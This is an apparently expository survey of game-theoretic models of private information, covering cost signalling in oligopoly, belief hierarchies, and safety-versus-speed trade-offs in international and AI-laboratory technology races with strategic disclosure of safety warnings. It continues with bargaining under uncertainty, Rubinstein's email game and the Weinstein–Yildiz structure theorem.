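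If the firms competed only once, firm 1 would charge 4.01 at low cost and 4.26 at high cost. These prices cannot be an equilibrium when there is a second period. A low-cost firm 1 would charge 4.26 too, because it would lose 0.125 now but gain 0.267 later, and firm 2 would stop treating 4.26 as proof of a high cost. To prove its cost, a high-cost firm 1 has to charge 4.38, the price at which a low-cost firm would lose as much now by imitating it as it would gain later. The higher price hurts a high-cost firm less because it earns a thinner margin on each sale it forgoes. It gives up 0.03 in the first period, but would lose 0.25 in the second if firm 2 mistook it for a low-cost firm.

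When firms choose quantities, firm 1 wants to look like a low-cost firm instead. In the Cournot market where the price is 12 minus total output, firm 2 makes 4 units in the second period if it thinks firm 1's cost is 0 and 4.17 if it thinks the cost is 0.5. A high-cost firm 1 would gain 0.618 by passing as a low-cost one. To show that its cost is low, a low-cost firm 1 has to produce so much in the first period that a high-cost firm would lose at least 0.618 by copying it.

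| First-period choice | Firm 1, if there were no second period (low cost; high cost) | Firm 1, signalling (low cost; high cost) | Firm 2, without and with signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 4.01; 4.26 | 4.01; 4.38 | 4.03; 4.05 |
| Output | 3.96; 3.71 | 4.58; 3.80 | 4.08; 3.90 |

These are separating equilibria, in which each type of firm 1 makes a different choice. Firm 2 knows the rule that firm 1 follows, so it correctly infers firm 1's cost from that choice. Firm 1 still has to distort its choice, because firm 2 expects the distortion. If a high-cost firm 1 charged its ordinary price of 4.26, firm 2 would mistake it for a low-cost firm.

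The distortion disappears when the two possible costs are far enough apart. In the Cournot market with costs of 0 or 3, a high-cost firm would gain 2.25 in the second period by passing as a low-cost one, but producing 3.75 units instead of 2.25 would lower its first-period profit by the same amount. Because the high-cost firm has no reason to imitate, a low-cost firm can show its cost by producing its ordinary output.

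When costs are close together, the distortion is large relative to the gap between them. The gain from misleading a rival is roughly proportional to the gap, but the loss from imitation grows with the square of the change in output, so if the gap shrinks a hundredfold, the difference in output needed to prove a low cost shrinks only about tenfold.

*Market share transparency, signaling and welfare* (Spector, 2021) uses this result to assess whether firms should see each other's market shares. In this model, both firms have hidden costs, and demand is so noisy that they can infer nothing about each other without market-share data. Publishing the data reveals the firms' costs for the second period and leads them to signal in the first. If firms choose quantities, publication always raises total welfare, and buyers also gain if the cost gap is small. If firms choose prices, buyers always lose.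 Spector therefore advises competition authorities to worry more about such data where firms compete on price.

Signalling also requires that nobody else can reveal the firm's private information. Bagwell and Ramey's *Oligopoly Limit Pricing* (1991) models several incumbents that all know the same industry-wide cost and face one potential entrant. The entrant sees every incumbent's price, and the incumbents cannot coordinate a deception, so they do not distort their prices.

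### A range of possible costs

In George Mailath's 1989 model of price competition, both firms have private costs, and each cost can lie anywhere in a range. Every firm then has to distinguish itself from firms with slightly lower costs. Sweeting, Tao and Yao (2021), in *Dynamic Oligopoly Pricing with Asymmetric Information*, restate Mailath's solution as a rule for how steeply a firm's price p must rise with its cost c:

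p′(c) = B / L,

where B is the future profit a firm gains if its rival thinks its cost is slightly higher, and L is the current profit it loses by charging slightly more. The firm with the lowest possible cost has no lower-cost firm to distinguish itself from, so it charges the price that maximises its current profit. Every other firm charges more than that.

The rule works only if a firm always benefits when rivals think its costs are higher, and if a firm with higher costs is always more willing to give up current profit to make them think so. Sweeting and colleagues show that both conditions can fail, for instance when signalling pushes prices too high. A separating equilibrium may then not exist.

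### Deciding how much to learn when prices will reveal it

So far, firm 1 has known its own cost from the start, but a firm launching a new product may have only a forecast, and it can pay for a better one. Jeitschko, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Information Acquisition, signaling and learning in duopoly*, study two price-setting firms that each buy an estimate of their own cost before competing twice. Each firm infers its rival's estimate from the rival's first price. After the first period, each firm learns its own actual cost but can still judge its rival's cost only from the rival's estimate.

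A more accurate estimate of its own cost helps a firm in the first period, because it can set a price closer to the right one for that cost. It hurts the firm in the second period, because the rival can infer more about the firm's cost from its first-period price, and firms that compete on price do better when their costs stay secret. The rival gains because it can better predict the firm's price.

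In the price-setting market above, suppose each firm's cost has a variance of 1. For each unit of variance that research adds to a firm's estimate, the firm gains 0.498 in the first period and loses 0.064 in the second. Its rival gains 0.036, and buyers gain 0.398 because they can buy more from whichever firm charges less. A firm deciding on its own how much research to buy ignores the gains to its rival and to buyers, so it buys too little.

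The table shows how much research each decision-maker would choose if one study cost 0.01 and gave an estimate with an error variance of 1, with fractions of a study allowed. The goods are closer substitutes in the last column, where a one-unit rise in the rival's price adds 1.8 units to a firm's sales instead of 1.

| Who decides | Studies per firm | Studies per firm, closer substitutes |
|---|---|---|
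| Each firm for itself | 5.58 | 3.96 |
| Each firm, if a trade association circulates the estimates after the first prices are set | 5.60 | 4.28 |
| A trade association that buys research for both firms | 5.85 | 5.37 |
| A planner who also counts buyers' gains | 8.31 | 6.02 |

The association counts the rival's gain but not the effect on buyers. Jeitschko and colleagues find that it buys less research than the planner would, unless the goods are very close substitutes. In that case, extra information hurts buyers and the association buys too much. The planner always values a little more research at exactly twice what it is worth to the firm.

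Firms buy slightly more research when the association circulates their estimates, because they no longer need to signal. A signalling firm charges more than the price that maximises its current profit, so it loses more from a further rise than it would gain from an equal cut. This makes price variation costly, and better information makes its price vary more, so the firm has less reason to buy research. Circulating the estimates always benefits buyers and raises total welfare, but it raises the firms' profits only if their costs are very uncertain. Otherwise they gain less from better information than they lose from the end of signalling, which had kept their first prices high.

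Unlike in Hauk and Hurkens's model, it makes no difference whether the firms can see how much research their rivals buy. A firm's price depends on its cost estimate but not on the estimate's precision, so a rival can infer the estimate from the price without knowing how much research the firm bought.

The size of the price distortion in this model is harder to believe. If the average cost is 1, signalling raises the average first price from 4.67 to 5.02, and the rise is the same however little the firms' costs vary. But in the example with two possible costs, the distortion shrank to zero as the two costs approached each other. The difference arises because Jeitschko and colleagues use a linear pricing rule under which every firm distorts its price. If there were a lowest possible estimate, the linear rule would break down. A firm that received that estimate could cut its price to the ordinary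 level, because its rival could not infer a lower one. The rule works for normally distributed estimates, which have no lowest value. Real costs have a minimum, so Mailath's rule is probably the better guide when uncertainty is small.

### Forecasting forecasts from a noisy price

In these models, a firm that sees its rival's price or output can work out exactly what the rival knew. Bonatti, Cisternas and Toikka (2017), in *Dynamic Oligopoly with Incomplete Information*, consider firms that never see each other's output. Each firm knows its own constant cost and adjusts its output continuously until a fixed end date. They all see a market price that depends on total output and random demand shocks.

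Firm 1 can learn about firm 2's cost from the price only after subtracting the effect of its own output. Firm 2 doesn't know that output, so it cannot tell what firm 1 concluded. If firm 1's next output depends on its conclusion, firm 2 needs a belief about firm 1's belief, firm 1 needs a belief about firm 2's belief, and so on. Townsend described this regress, but here the firms compete directly.

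Bonatti and colleagues stop the regress with a technique that Foster and Viswanathan developed in 1996 for a model of insider trading. They look for equilibria in which all firms follow the same rule, with each firm's output a linear function of its own cost and past prices. Costs and demand shocks are normally distributed. Everybody can calculate how an outsider who knows the rule but sees only the prices would estimate the average cost. Bonatti and colleagues call this estimate the public belief. The only other information a firm has is its own cost, because its past outputs follow from that cost and past prices.

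Firm 1's estimate of its rivals' average cost is therefore

z × (public belief) + (1 − z) × (its own cost),

where z depends only on the date. With two firms, z starts at 1, when prices have revealed nothing, and rises towards 2. At 2, firm 1 knows the total of the two costs and simply subtracts its own.

Suppose prices have halved the outsider's variance about the total cost, which makes z equal to 4/3. The public belief is 3.5 and firm 1's cost is 2. Firm 1 then expects firm 2's cost to be 4. It expects firm 2 to use the same formula, and so to estimate firm 1's cost at 3.33. The next two orders of expectation are 3.56 and 3.48. Each expectation is a third as far from 3.5 as the one before, on the opposite side.

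A firm's cost, the public belief and the date thus determine its entire belief hierarchy. If a firm departs from the rule, only that firm knows, and it has to track one more number, which is what the public belief would have been had it followed the rule.

The method depends on the firms being alike. If they differed, the public belief would become a list of estimates, one for each firm, and Bonatti and colleagues describe the resulting equations as daunting. Equilibria of this kind also fail to exist if the incentive to signal is too strong, which happens when firms don't discount future profits and the market lasts long enough.

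### How the market settles down

At first, each firm produces more than would maximize its current profit, to push the price down and make its rivals think its cost is low. A firm that believes its rivals' costs are high has an additional reason to produce more, which is to signal that it holds this belief and will therefore produce aggressively in future. This additional incentive works through the rivals' second-order beliefs and exists only because the firm's own belief is private.

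Firms signal less as they learn, because a change in the price then alters beliefs less and there is less time left to profit from it. If the expected average cost is below the highest price buyers would pay, the price starts below the level it would have if all costs were common knowledge, and tends to rise. If the firms compete for long enough, their outputs approach those they would choose under common knowledge. In a market of three or more firms, they never learn which rival has which cost, but with linear demand they need to know only the average.

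A firm's output depends most strongly on its own cost in the middle of this process. Learning strengthens the dependence over time, because a high-cost firm cuts its output further once it expects its rivals to have learned that they can expand. Signalling also makes output depend on cost, since low-cost firms signal more, but this effect weakens over time. An efficient firm can therefore temporarily win a larger market share than it will keep in the long run. On average, buyers do better throughout than they would with full information. Firms do worse at the beginning and the end, but in some markets they do better in between, because the lowest-cost firms produce more of the output.

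Signalling need not fade if costs change over time. In the model of Sweeting and colleagues, each firm's cost drifts from period to period and its price reveals its current cost exactly, so firms do not have to forecast each other's forecasts. Because its cost keeps changing, each firm has to signal it again every period. A firm's higher price leads its rivals to charge more, which raises the price it needs to signal its own cost. The model can explain why American brewers raised prices after the 2008 joint venture between Miller and Coors, though Sweeting and colleagues fitted it only to price movements before the venture. They acknowledge that some model of tacit collusion might fit the same data perfectly.

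The number of firms matters less for output signalling than for price signalling. In *Output Signaling in Oligopoly*, Sweeting, Tao and Wang (2024) report that price signalling can raise average prices by 12 per cent with two firms, but by only 1.5 per cent with four and 0.5 per cent with six. They find that when firms choose quantities instead, the effect of signalling can be larger with seven firms than with two. If demand is linear and goods are identical, a single rival cuts its output by half a unit when it expects a firm to make one more unit, whereas six rivals together cut theirs by six-sevenths of a unit. A firm can therefore still gain from signalling a low cost when it has many rivals.

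### Learning how rivals' costs are distributed

All these firms know the probability distribution from which their rivals' costs are drawn. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (Tao and Xu, 2026) drops this assumption. Its players meet repeatedly, and each starts with its own belief about the distribution of types. After each round, all types become public and the players update their beliefs. Tao and Xu prove that, under suitable conditions, play approaches the equilibrium that would hold if everyone knew the true distribution, and they bound how far play can be from that equilibrium after a given number of rounds. They apply the model to firms that compete on price.

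The firms in this model have no reason to signal, because their types become public whatever they charge and they care only about the current round's payoff. Tao and Xu also assume that the players' opinions and attitudes to risk are common knowledge, which they say is to avoid another hierarchy of beliefs. Two firms may therefore disagree about how common low costs are, but each knows the other's opinion.

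## What happens in a technology race when rivals learn each other's progress?

A competitor in a technology race that learns how far its rival has got may speed up, give up or cut corners on safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing for a powerful and dangerous technology, such as a biological weapon or an advanced AI system. An accident would harm both states, so each cares how carefully the winner works.

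### Trading safety for speed

Each state has a research capability x, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows research, so the state's performance in the race is x − s. The winner deploys the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and the technology works, 1 − η if its rival wins and the technology works, and 0 in a disaster. The number η, between 0 and 1, measures enmity. At η = 1, a state considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

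Luck also matters. A state that leads by d in performance wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−md)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.5 wins 62 per cent of the time when m is 1 and 95 per cent when m is 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low decisiveness with novel research, where nobody knows which approach will work, and high decisiveness with improvements to an existing technology.

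Suppose the two states are equally capable and both know it. A little more safety, say 0.01, pays off only if the state wins, which happens half the time. It also lowers the chance of winning by 0.01 × m/4, and losing costs the state ηs. The two effects balance at

s = 2/(ηm),

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With enmity at 0.9, the states choose full safety when m is 2, but only 0.37 when m is 6 and 0.11 when m is 20.

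### Open and secret races

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. In the second, each knows only its own. In the third, both capabilities are public.

Publishing capabilities can make states more or less careful, depending on how close their capabilities turn out to be. If they are far apart, the leader can be careful without losing its lead, and the laggard has little to gain from rushing. If they are close, each can overtake the other by cutting safety slightly, so both cut it a lot.

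With enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6, and riskier above it. The danger in a public race comes from close rivals, who become much more careful as decisiveness falls and luck matters more. In a private race, the danger comes mainly from weak states, which take risks because they expect to be behind, and their behaviour changes more slowly as decisiveness falls. In the limit where the better performer always wins, the formulas give a disaster risk of about 49.5 per cent in both races, so the gap between them does not keep growing as decisiveness rises above 6.

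The limit is easier to work through with enmity at 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. If information is private and state 2 sets its safety at half its capability, its performance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If state 1 has capability x and chooses safety s, it wins with probability x − s, so its expected payoff is s(x − s). This is highest at s = x/2, so the same rule is a best response for state 1. When both states follow this rule, the more capable one wins. The winner's capability averages 4/3 and its safety 2/3, which leaves a disaster risk of 1/3.

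With public information, the laggard gives up all safety to try to catch up. The leader can use its whole lead for safety and stay just ahead, so its safety equals its lead, or 1 if the lead is larger than 1. The leader's safety averages 7/12, so the disaster risk rises to 5/12.

The average lead is 2/3, the same as the winner's average safety under private information. Risk is 1/12 higher under public information only because safety cannot rise above 1, so a state that leads by 1.5 is no safer than one that leads by 1. If capabilities ranged only from 0 to 1, no lead could exceed 1 and the risk would be 2/3 in both regimes. If they ranged from 0 to 4, the risk would be 8 per cent with private information and 23 per cent with public information.

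When the states don't know even their own capabilities, the risk in this example is zero. Neither knows whether it is ahead or behind, and neither would gain on balance from a small cut in safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the risk in this case is never higher than under private information. The risk also depends on who can cause an accident. If the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's, each state bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. In this example, both then halve their safety, which raises the risk from zero to 50 per cent.

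In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a race that the better performer always wins. They found that public information is more dangerous than private information when enmity is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues derive the same strategies as a limiting case of their own model and show that the conclusion can reverse when research involves enough luck.

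### Who knows that the rival knows?

In all three regimes, who knows what is common knowledge. The table shows how much this matters in the same limiting case, with the states' capabilities set at 1.5 and 1.2. It adds two situations in which a state has secretly learned its rival's capability and assumes that the rival knows only its own capability.

| Situation | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Winner | Disaster risk |
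|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows only its own capability | 0.75 | 0.60 | Leader | 25% |
| The laggard has secretly learned the leader's | 0.75 | 0.45 | Laggard | 55% |
| Each has secretly learned the other's | 0.90 | 0.45 | Laggard | 55% |
| Both capabilities are common knowledge | 0.30 | 0 | Leader | 70% |

In the last two rows, both states know both capabilities. In the third row, the leader expects the laggard to perform at 0.60, so it raises its own safety to 0.90. The laggard expects the leader to perform at 0.75 and does just enough to beat that. In the last row, the capabilities are common knowledge. The leader now realises that the laggard will do everything it can to catch up, so it cuts its safety to 0.30. The winner changes and the risk rises by 15 percentage points, although neither state has learned anything new about the other's capability.

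Averaged over all possible capabilities, undetected spying by one state raises its chance of winning from one-half to three-quarters but leaves the disaster risk at one-third. The spy takes more risk when the rivals are close, and less when it finds that it is well ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give four historical examples. In the space race, the rivals were close and could see each other's progress, and the United States made its delayed satellite project a priority again after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Most states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have not tried to catch up. In the missile race of the 1950s, each side's capabilities were private, and the United States built quickly because it thought it was behind.

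The missile race fits the model least well. Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. In 1961 the United States, which had 40 missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had 4. In the model's private regime, states may be uncertain, but they start from correct probabilities and cannot bluff. The American build-up came from a false belief, which the Soviet leadership had encouraged. The build-up is therefore better evidence that beliefs about a rival matter than that this model is right.

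### A safety warning that gives away progress

Emery-Xu and colleagues take the information regime as given, but a competitor can often choose what to reveal. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) considers an AI laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning helps defenders prepare, but it also gives a rival reason to suspect that the laboratory has made progress, since advanced projects are more likely to produce such findings.

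Ding's motivating case is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access and launched a project to help defenders fix them. The chief executive of OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that public records cannot show whether OpenAI changed its plans in response. The announcement also included benchmark results, so competitors could learn about Mythos's abilities directly. Ding's theoretical model removes this complication by assuming that a warning proves only that the hazard exists.

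In Ding's numerical example, 70 per cent of dangerous findings come from laboratories that have reached a technical milestone. Laboratory A has such a finding and knows whether it has reached the milestone. Its rival, B, can keep to its schedule or accelerate. If B accelerates, it gains 10 if A has reached the milestone and nothing otherwise. B also loses 3 by accelerating, plus another 3 from added risk if the hazard has been confirmed. Once the hazard is confirmed, B therefore accelerates only if it thinks there is at least a 60 per cent chance that A has reached the milestone.

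A gets a benefit b from issuing a warning and incurs a verification cost that is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 12. When B accelerates, A loses 3 if it is advanced and 1 if it is less advanced.

Suppose b is 4. If B never responded to warnings, an advanced A and a less advanced A would warn equally often, so after a warning B would still think A was advanced with probability 70 per cent, and would want to accelerate. But if B always accelerated after a warning, an advanced A would warn only when its cost was below 1, and a less advanced A when its cost was below 3. The probability that a warning came from an advanced A would then fall to 44 per cent, and B would do better to keep to its schedule.

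In equilibrium, when A has a dangerous finding, it issues a warning 18 per cent of the time if it is advanced and 28 per cent of the time if it is not. After a warning, B is exactly 60 per cent sure that A is advanced. This makes B indifferent between accelerating and not accelerating, and it accelerates after 61 per cent of warnings. B's response depends on how willing A is to warn, which depends on what A expects B to conclude.

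Compulsory publication would remove this selection. B would be 70 per cent sure after each report and would always accelerate.

### Paying for warnings

A government might subsidise warnings to encourage them. The benefit b includes any subsidy and A's own gain from making an accident less likely. In the example, defensive work after a warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points. A would lose 25 in an accident, so a warning is worth 0.75 to A without a subsidy. Acceleration by B raises the probability of an accident by 4 percentage points.

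| Subsidy | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | B's belief that A is advanced | B accelerates after a warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% | 5.3% | 60% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11.3% | 17.5% | 60% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18.2% | 28.3% | 60% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 61% | 100% | +0.077 |

The second and third columns show shares of the laboratories that have a dangerous finding, while the last column covers all projects, most of which have no such finding.

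If B's behaviour stayed the same, a larger subsidy would bring in proportionally more advanced laboratories, and B would become more confident that a warning came from one of them. B therefore accelerates more often, which discourages advanced laboratories until B's belief returns to 60 per cent. An official who checked only the number and technical content of the warnings would see more reports from the same mix of laboratories and might miss the faster race. B's belief stays at exactly 60 per cent because B has a single threshold. If there are many possible rivals with different costs of accelerating, Ding finds that the belief rises slightly with the subsidy.

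Without a subsidy, voluntary warnings always lower the accident risk in this model, because laboratory A issues one only if its gain from the defensive work exceeds its verification cost plus its losses from B's response, including the extra accident risk. A subsidy can lead A to issue a warning that doesn't lower the risk, and so can publicity. If warnings also attract customers, as the marketing complaint implies, a laboratory's willingness to issue one is no longer good evidence that the warning makes people safer.

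The result also requires B to know about the subsidy. If the subsidy rises publicly from 3.25 to 4.25, B accelerates after 76 per cent of warnings, and the accident risk is 0.002 percentage points higher than with no warnings. If A receives the increase in secret, B continues to accelerate after 61 per cent of warnings. Laboratories warn more often, and advanced ones now account for 63 per cent of the warnings, though B still believes they account for 60 per cent. The accident risk is then 0.034 percentage points lower than with no warnings. In Ding's model, as in the race model, what each side can observe and what each stands to gain are common knowledge.

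A confidential channel to defenders changes the outcome more than a subsidy does. Suppose B cannot see confidential reports, but they reach fewer defenders and so lower the accident risk by 2 points instead of 3. With the subsidy at 3.25, A gives up 0.25 by choosing the confidential channel. An advanced laboratory will still choose it if B accelerates after more than one in twelve public warnings, because the laboratory loses 3 when B accelerates, and 0.25 is a twelfth of that.

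B accelerates after only 8 per cent of public warnings. If it accelerated more often, every advanced laboratory would report in confidence, public warnings would come only from less advanced ones, and B would have no reason to respond. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so confidentially, and B's belief after a public warning is still 60 per cent. Accident risk falls by 0.159 points, more than six times as much as with public warnings alone. This assumes that the confidential channel does not leak.

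### When news of progress deters a rival

In Ding's example, the market is still open to a challenger, so B accelerates when it thinks A is advanced. If A's lead were insurmountable, the same news would discourage B, and advanced laboratories would be more willing to disclose their progress. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) study when revealing a breakthrough persuades a rival to stop its research. In Shao, Wu and Zhang's (2026) model, a milestone shows a rival that the technology is feasible, which encourages it, and that the firm is further ahead, which discourages it. Firms disclose the milestone when the second effect is stronger.

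Deterrence depends on how much it would cost the rival to continue. Kocourek's *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, which uses an earlier version of the patent-race model, found that a firm gains from revealing a breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival has not already revealed one. In Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (2008), a leader publishes interim results to show its commitment to the project, even though the results may help its rival. When development is cheap, the leader can deter the rival just as well without publishing. A larger prize can also favour secrecy. Kim and Poggi's *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (2025) finds that very strong rewards for winning discourage firms from disclosing breakthroughs, which slows innovation.

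A firm that hears nothing from its rival has to judge whether the rival has made no progress or is hiding it. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms competing on a two-stage project whose first stage may be impossible. A firm that solves the first stage can publish the solution and collect a reward, but its rival can then start on the second stage too. In the only symmetric equilibrium, firms publish an early success, conceal a later one, and quit if they have not succeeded by a certain date. A firm that succeeds shortly before that date conceals it because its rival is about to give up.

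Suppose the first stage of a project has a 50 per cent chance of being possible, and a firm takes a year on average to solve it if it is. After a year of failure, a firm working alone would estimate a 27 per cent chance that the stage is possible. If the firm also has a rival that would have published any success but has published nothing, the estimate falls to 12 per cent. If the rival would have concealed a success until it had also finished the second stage, which takes another year on average, its silence is weaker evidence and the estimate is 21 per cent. The firm's estimate for its own project therefore depends on when it believes its rival would disclose a success.

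Hidden progress can make competitors either more cautious or more hasty. In *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025) study two players who each receive private evidence about a risky project and want to invest first. A player who invests first has to consider that the rival may have held back because of bad news. Players therefore wait for more evidence when their signals are more likely to be private. In Bai's *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022), the players also cannot see each other's investments, so each may already have lost without knowing it. This gives both a stronger reason to hurry, and they gather less information as a result.

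### Going to war over what the enemy knows

States that could settle a dispute peacefully may still fight if they don't know each other's strength. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* shows that even states that start with no private information have reason to hide how much they invest in their armed forces, although this secrecy creates a risk of war. In both cases, the uncertainty is first-order because it concerns military strength. Chadefaux's *What the Enemy Knows* shows that uncertainty about what the other side knows can also lead to war.

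In the model, country A demands a share of a disputed territory, and country B accepts or fights. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war costs each side 0.1. A wins a war with probability 0.4 if it is weak and 0.8 if it is strong. A knows which it is, and there is a 25 per cent chance that it is weak.

If it is common knowledge that B has discovered A's strength, there is no war. A demands 0.5 if it is weak and 0.9 if it is strong, and B accepts because it would do no better by fighting. There is also an equilibrium without war if it is common knowledge that B has not discovered A's strength. In that equilibrium, A demands 0.8 whether it is weak or strong. B accepts because it expects A to win with probability 0.7, so it would get 0.2 from a war, the same as it gets by accepting.

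Now suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that B has discovered A's strength, and A cannot tell whether B has. A weak A can be sure of getting 0.5 by demanding it. If it bluffs by demanding 0.8, it gets 0.8 when B is ignorant and 0.3 from a war when B is informed. Bluffing averages 0.6, which is more than 0.5, so a weak A bluffs. A strong A also demands 0.8, because an ignorant B would take any higher demand for a bluff. War therefore breaks out whenever A is weak and B knows it, which happens 10 per cent of the time.

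When the two countries fight, both know that A is weak, so they agree about who is likely to win. They fight because A did not know that B knew about its weakness.

B would like to tell A what it has learned, but an ignorant B would claim the same knowledge, because a weak A that believed the claim would demand only 0.5. So A has no reason to believe B, and Chadefaux proves that messages B cannot back up do not change the probability of war.

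More rounds of bargaining may not prevent war either. A could start with a high demand and lower it each time B refuses, so that the less B suspects A is weak, the sooner it accepts. To be certain of avoiding war, A would have to lower its demand to one B would accept even if B were sure A was weak. If A thinks B is unlikely to be that sure, A does better to lower its demand more slowly and risk a war.

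B also has limited patience. With the numbers above, a B that knows A is weak can get 0.5 by fighting now. A settlement can give it at most 0.7, because a weak A would rather fight than accept less than 0.3. If each round of delay reduces the value of a settlement by a tenth, B will wait no more than three rounds. Four different levels of suspicion on B's side may then be enough to prevent peace from being guaranteed, even if the countries could bargain forever.

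## Can a doubt at a very high order overturn an equilibrium?

In the crisis model, a few levels of suspicion could keep two countries from a guaranteed peace. In an older example, no finite number of reassurances is enough. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that two players can know which game they are in, know that the other knows, and so on through many levels, and still be in a very different position from players who have common knowledge of it.

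### An exchange of confirmations

Two firms can each invest in a new charging network or wait. A firm that waits earns 0. If both invest, each earns θ. A firm that invests alone earns θ − 5. Weinstein and Yildiz use these payoffs in their version of Rubinstein's game. In the good state θ is 2, so a firm earns 2 if both invest and −3 if it invests alone. In the bad state θ is −2, so investing loses money whatever the other firm does.

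If it is common knowledge that the state is good, both firms investing is an equilibrium, and so is both waiting. A firm that thinks the other will invest with probability p expects 2p − 3(1 − p) from investing, so it will invest only if p is at least 60 per cent.

Now suppose the two states are equally likely and only firm 1 learns which has occurred. If the state is good, firm 1's computer automatically emails firm 2. Firm 2's computer confirms receipt, firm 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is. Each firm sees how many messages its own computer has sent and received, then makes its choice. In the good state the computers send 100 messages on average, and a firm whose computer has sent and received k messages in total has k orders of knowledge that the state is good.

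Neither firm ever invests. The argument starts with the firm that knows least.

1. In the bad state, firm 1 waits.
2. If firm 2 has received nothing, either the state is bad, which had a chance of 0.5, or the first message got lost, which had a chance of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Firm 2 is therefore 99 per cent sure that the state is bad, and it waits.
3. Suppose firm 1 knows the state is good but has received no confirmation. Either its own message got lost (a chance of 0.01) or firm 2's reply did (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The chance that firm 2 received nothing is 50.25 per cent, and in that case firm 2 waits. Firm 1 can be at most 49.75 per cent confident that firm 2 will invest, so it waits too.
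4. Suppose firm 2 has received one message and nothing since. Either its confirmation got lost or firm 1's next message did, with the same odds as before. In the first case it faces the firm 1 of step 3, which waits, so firm 2 waits.

The last step repeats indefinitely. A firm that has sent 500 messages still thinks its last message was slightly more likely to have been lost than delivered. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022), in *Rubinstein's Proof*, run the same induction with a loss of 4 for taking the risky action alone. The induction works for any chance of losing a message, however small, because a lost message is always slightly more likely than a delivered message followed by a lost reply.

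The confirmations overturn the equilibrium here. If firm 1's computer sent a single message and firm 2's could not reply, there would be an equilibrium in which firm 1 invests whenever the state is good and firm 2 invests whenever it receives the message. Firm 1 would be 99 per cent confident that firm 2 would invest, and would expect to earn 1.95. When replies are possible, firm 1 can notice that one is missing.

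*Faulty Communication* reports that the conclusion from the email example still holds when the timing of messages is more realistic. It also holds for more than two players who have public meetings but never all meet at once, and it may hold when players choose whether to communicate.

In the Cournot market, doubts at high orders faded because each firm passed on only half of any change in what it expected. An investing firm instead switches completely from one action to the other when its confidence crosses 60 per cent, so a doubt at the bottom of the chain of beliefs reaches the top without weakening.

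### Messages that make everybody invest

Remote doubts don't necessarily make players cautious, though the email game might suggest they do because waiting is the safer choice. To show this, Weinstein and Yildiz replace the bad state with an excellent one, in which θ is 6 and a firm earns 1 even if it invests alone. Firm 1's computer still sends a message only when θ is 2, and each message now has an even chance of getting lost.

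In the excellent state, firm 1 invests whatever it expects firm 2 to do. If firm 2 has received nothing, it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the state is excellent, so investing is worth at least 6 × ⅔ − 3 × ⅓ = 3, and it invests. If firm 1 knows θ is 2 but has received no confirmation, it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that firm 2 has received nothing and will invest. Two-thirds is more than 60 per cent, so firm 1 invests, and the same argument applies at each later step, as before.

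So even if a researcher establishes that both firms know θ is 2, that both know that both know it, and so on up to fifty orders, she cannot tell whether they will invest or wait. The firms may have common knowledge that θ is 2, in which case either choice is reasonable. They may instead have started out worrying about a bad state, in which case they will wait, or hoping for an excellent one, in which case they will invest.

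### Rationalizable actions

To say how general this is, we need to know which actions a player could reasonably take, called its rationalizable actions. These are the actions left after repeatedly removing those that are not best responses. Rationalizability is a weaker requirement than equilibrium, because each player needs a sensible reason for its action but may be wrong about what the others will do.

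Suppose a leading retailer and a follower each open a shop in one of three towns, North, South or East. The leader earns 3 in North or South if the follower goes elsewhere and 0 if the follower opens there too. In East the leader earns 1 whatever the follower does. The follower earns nothing unless it picks the leader's town, where it earns 2 in North or South and 5 in East.

The leader should never choose East. Whatever it believes, at least one of North and South has no more than a 50 per cent chance of attracting the follower, so that town is worth at least 1.5 to the leader. Since the leader won't choose East, the follower has no reason to go there either, although East was the follower's most profitable town at the start.

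No more choices can be removed. The leader chooses the town where it doesn't expect the follower to be, and the follower chooses the town where it expects the leader to be. Each remaining choice is therefore a best response to another remaining choice, so all four combinations of North and South are rationalizable. In the only equilibrium, each firm picks between the two towns at random, with even odds.

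### The structure theorem

Weinstein and Yildiz's *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007) shows that what happened in the two email games can happen in nearly any game with more than one rationalizable action. The theorem covers games with finitely many players and actions, where payoffs depend on a parameter. Its richness assumption is that for every action of every player, some parameter value makes that action strictly better than the player's other actions, whatever the other players do.

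If an action is rationalizable for a type in a model with finitely many types, then under the richness assumption there is another type for which it is the only rationalizable action. For any number k, we can choose this second type so that its first k orders of belief are as close as we like to the original's.

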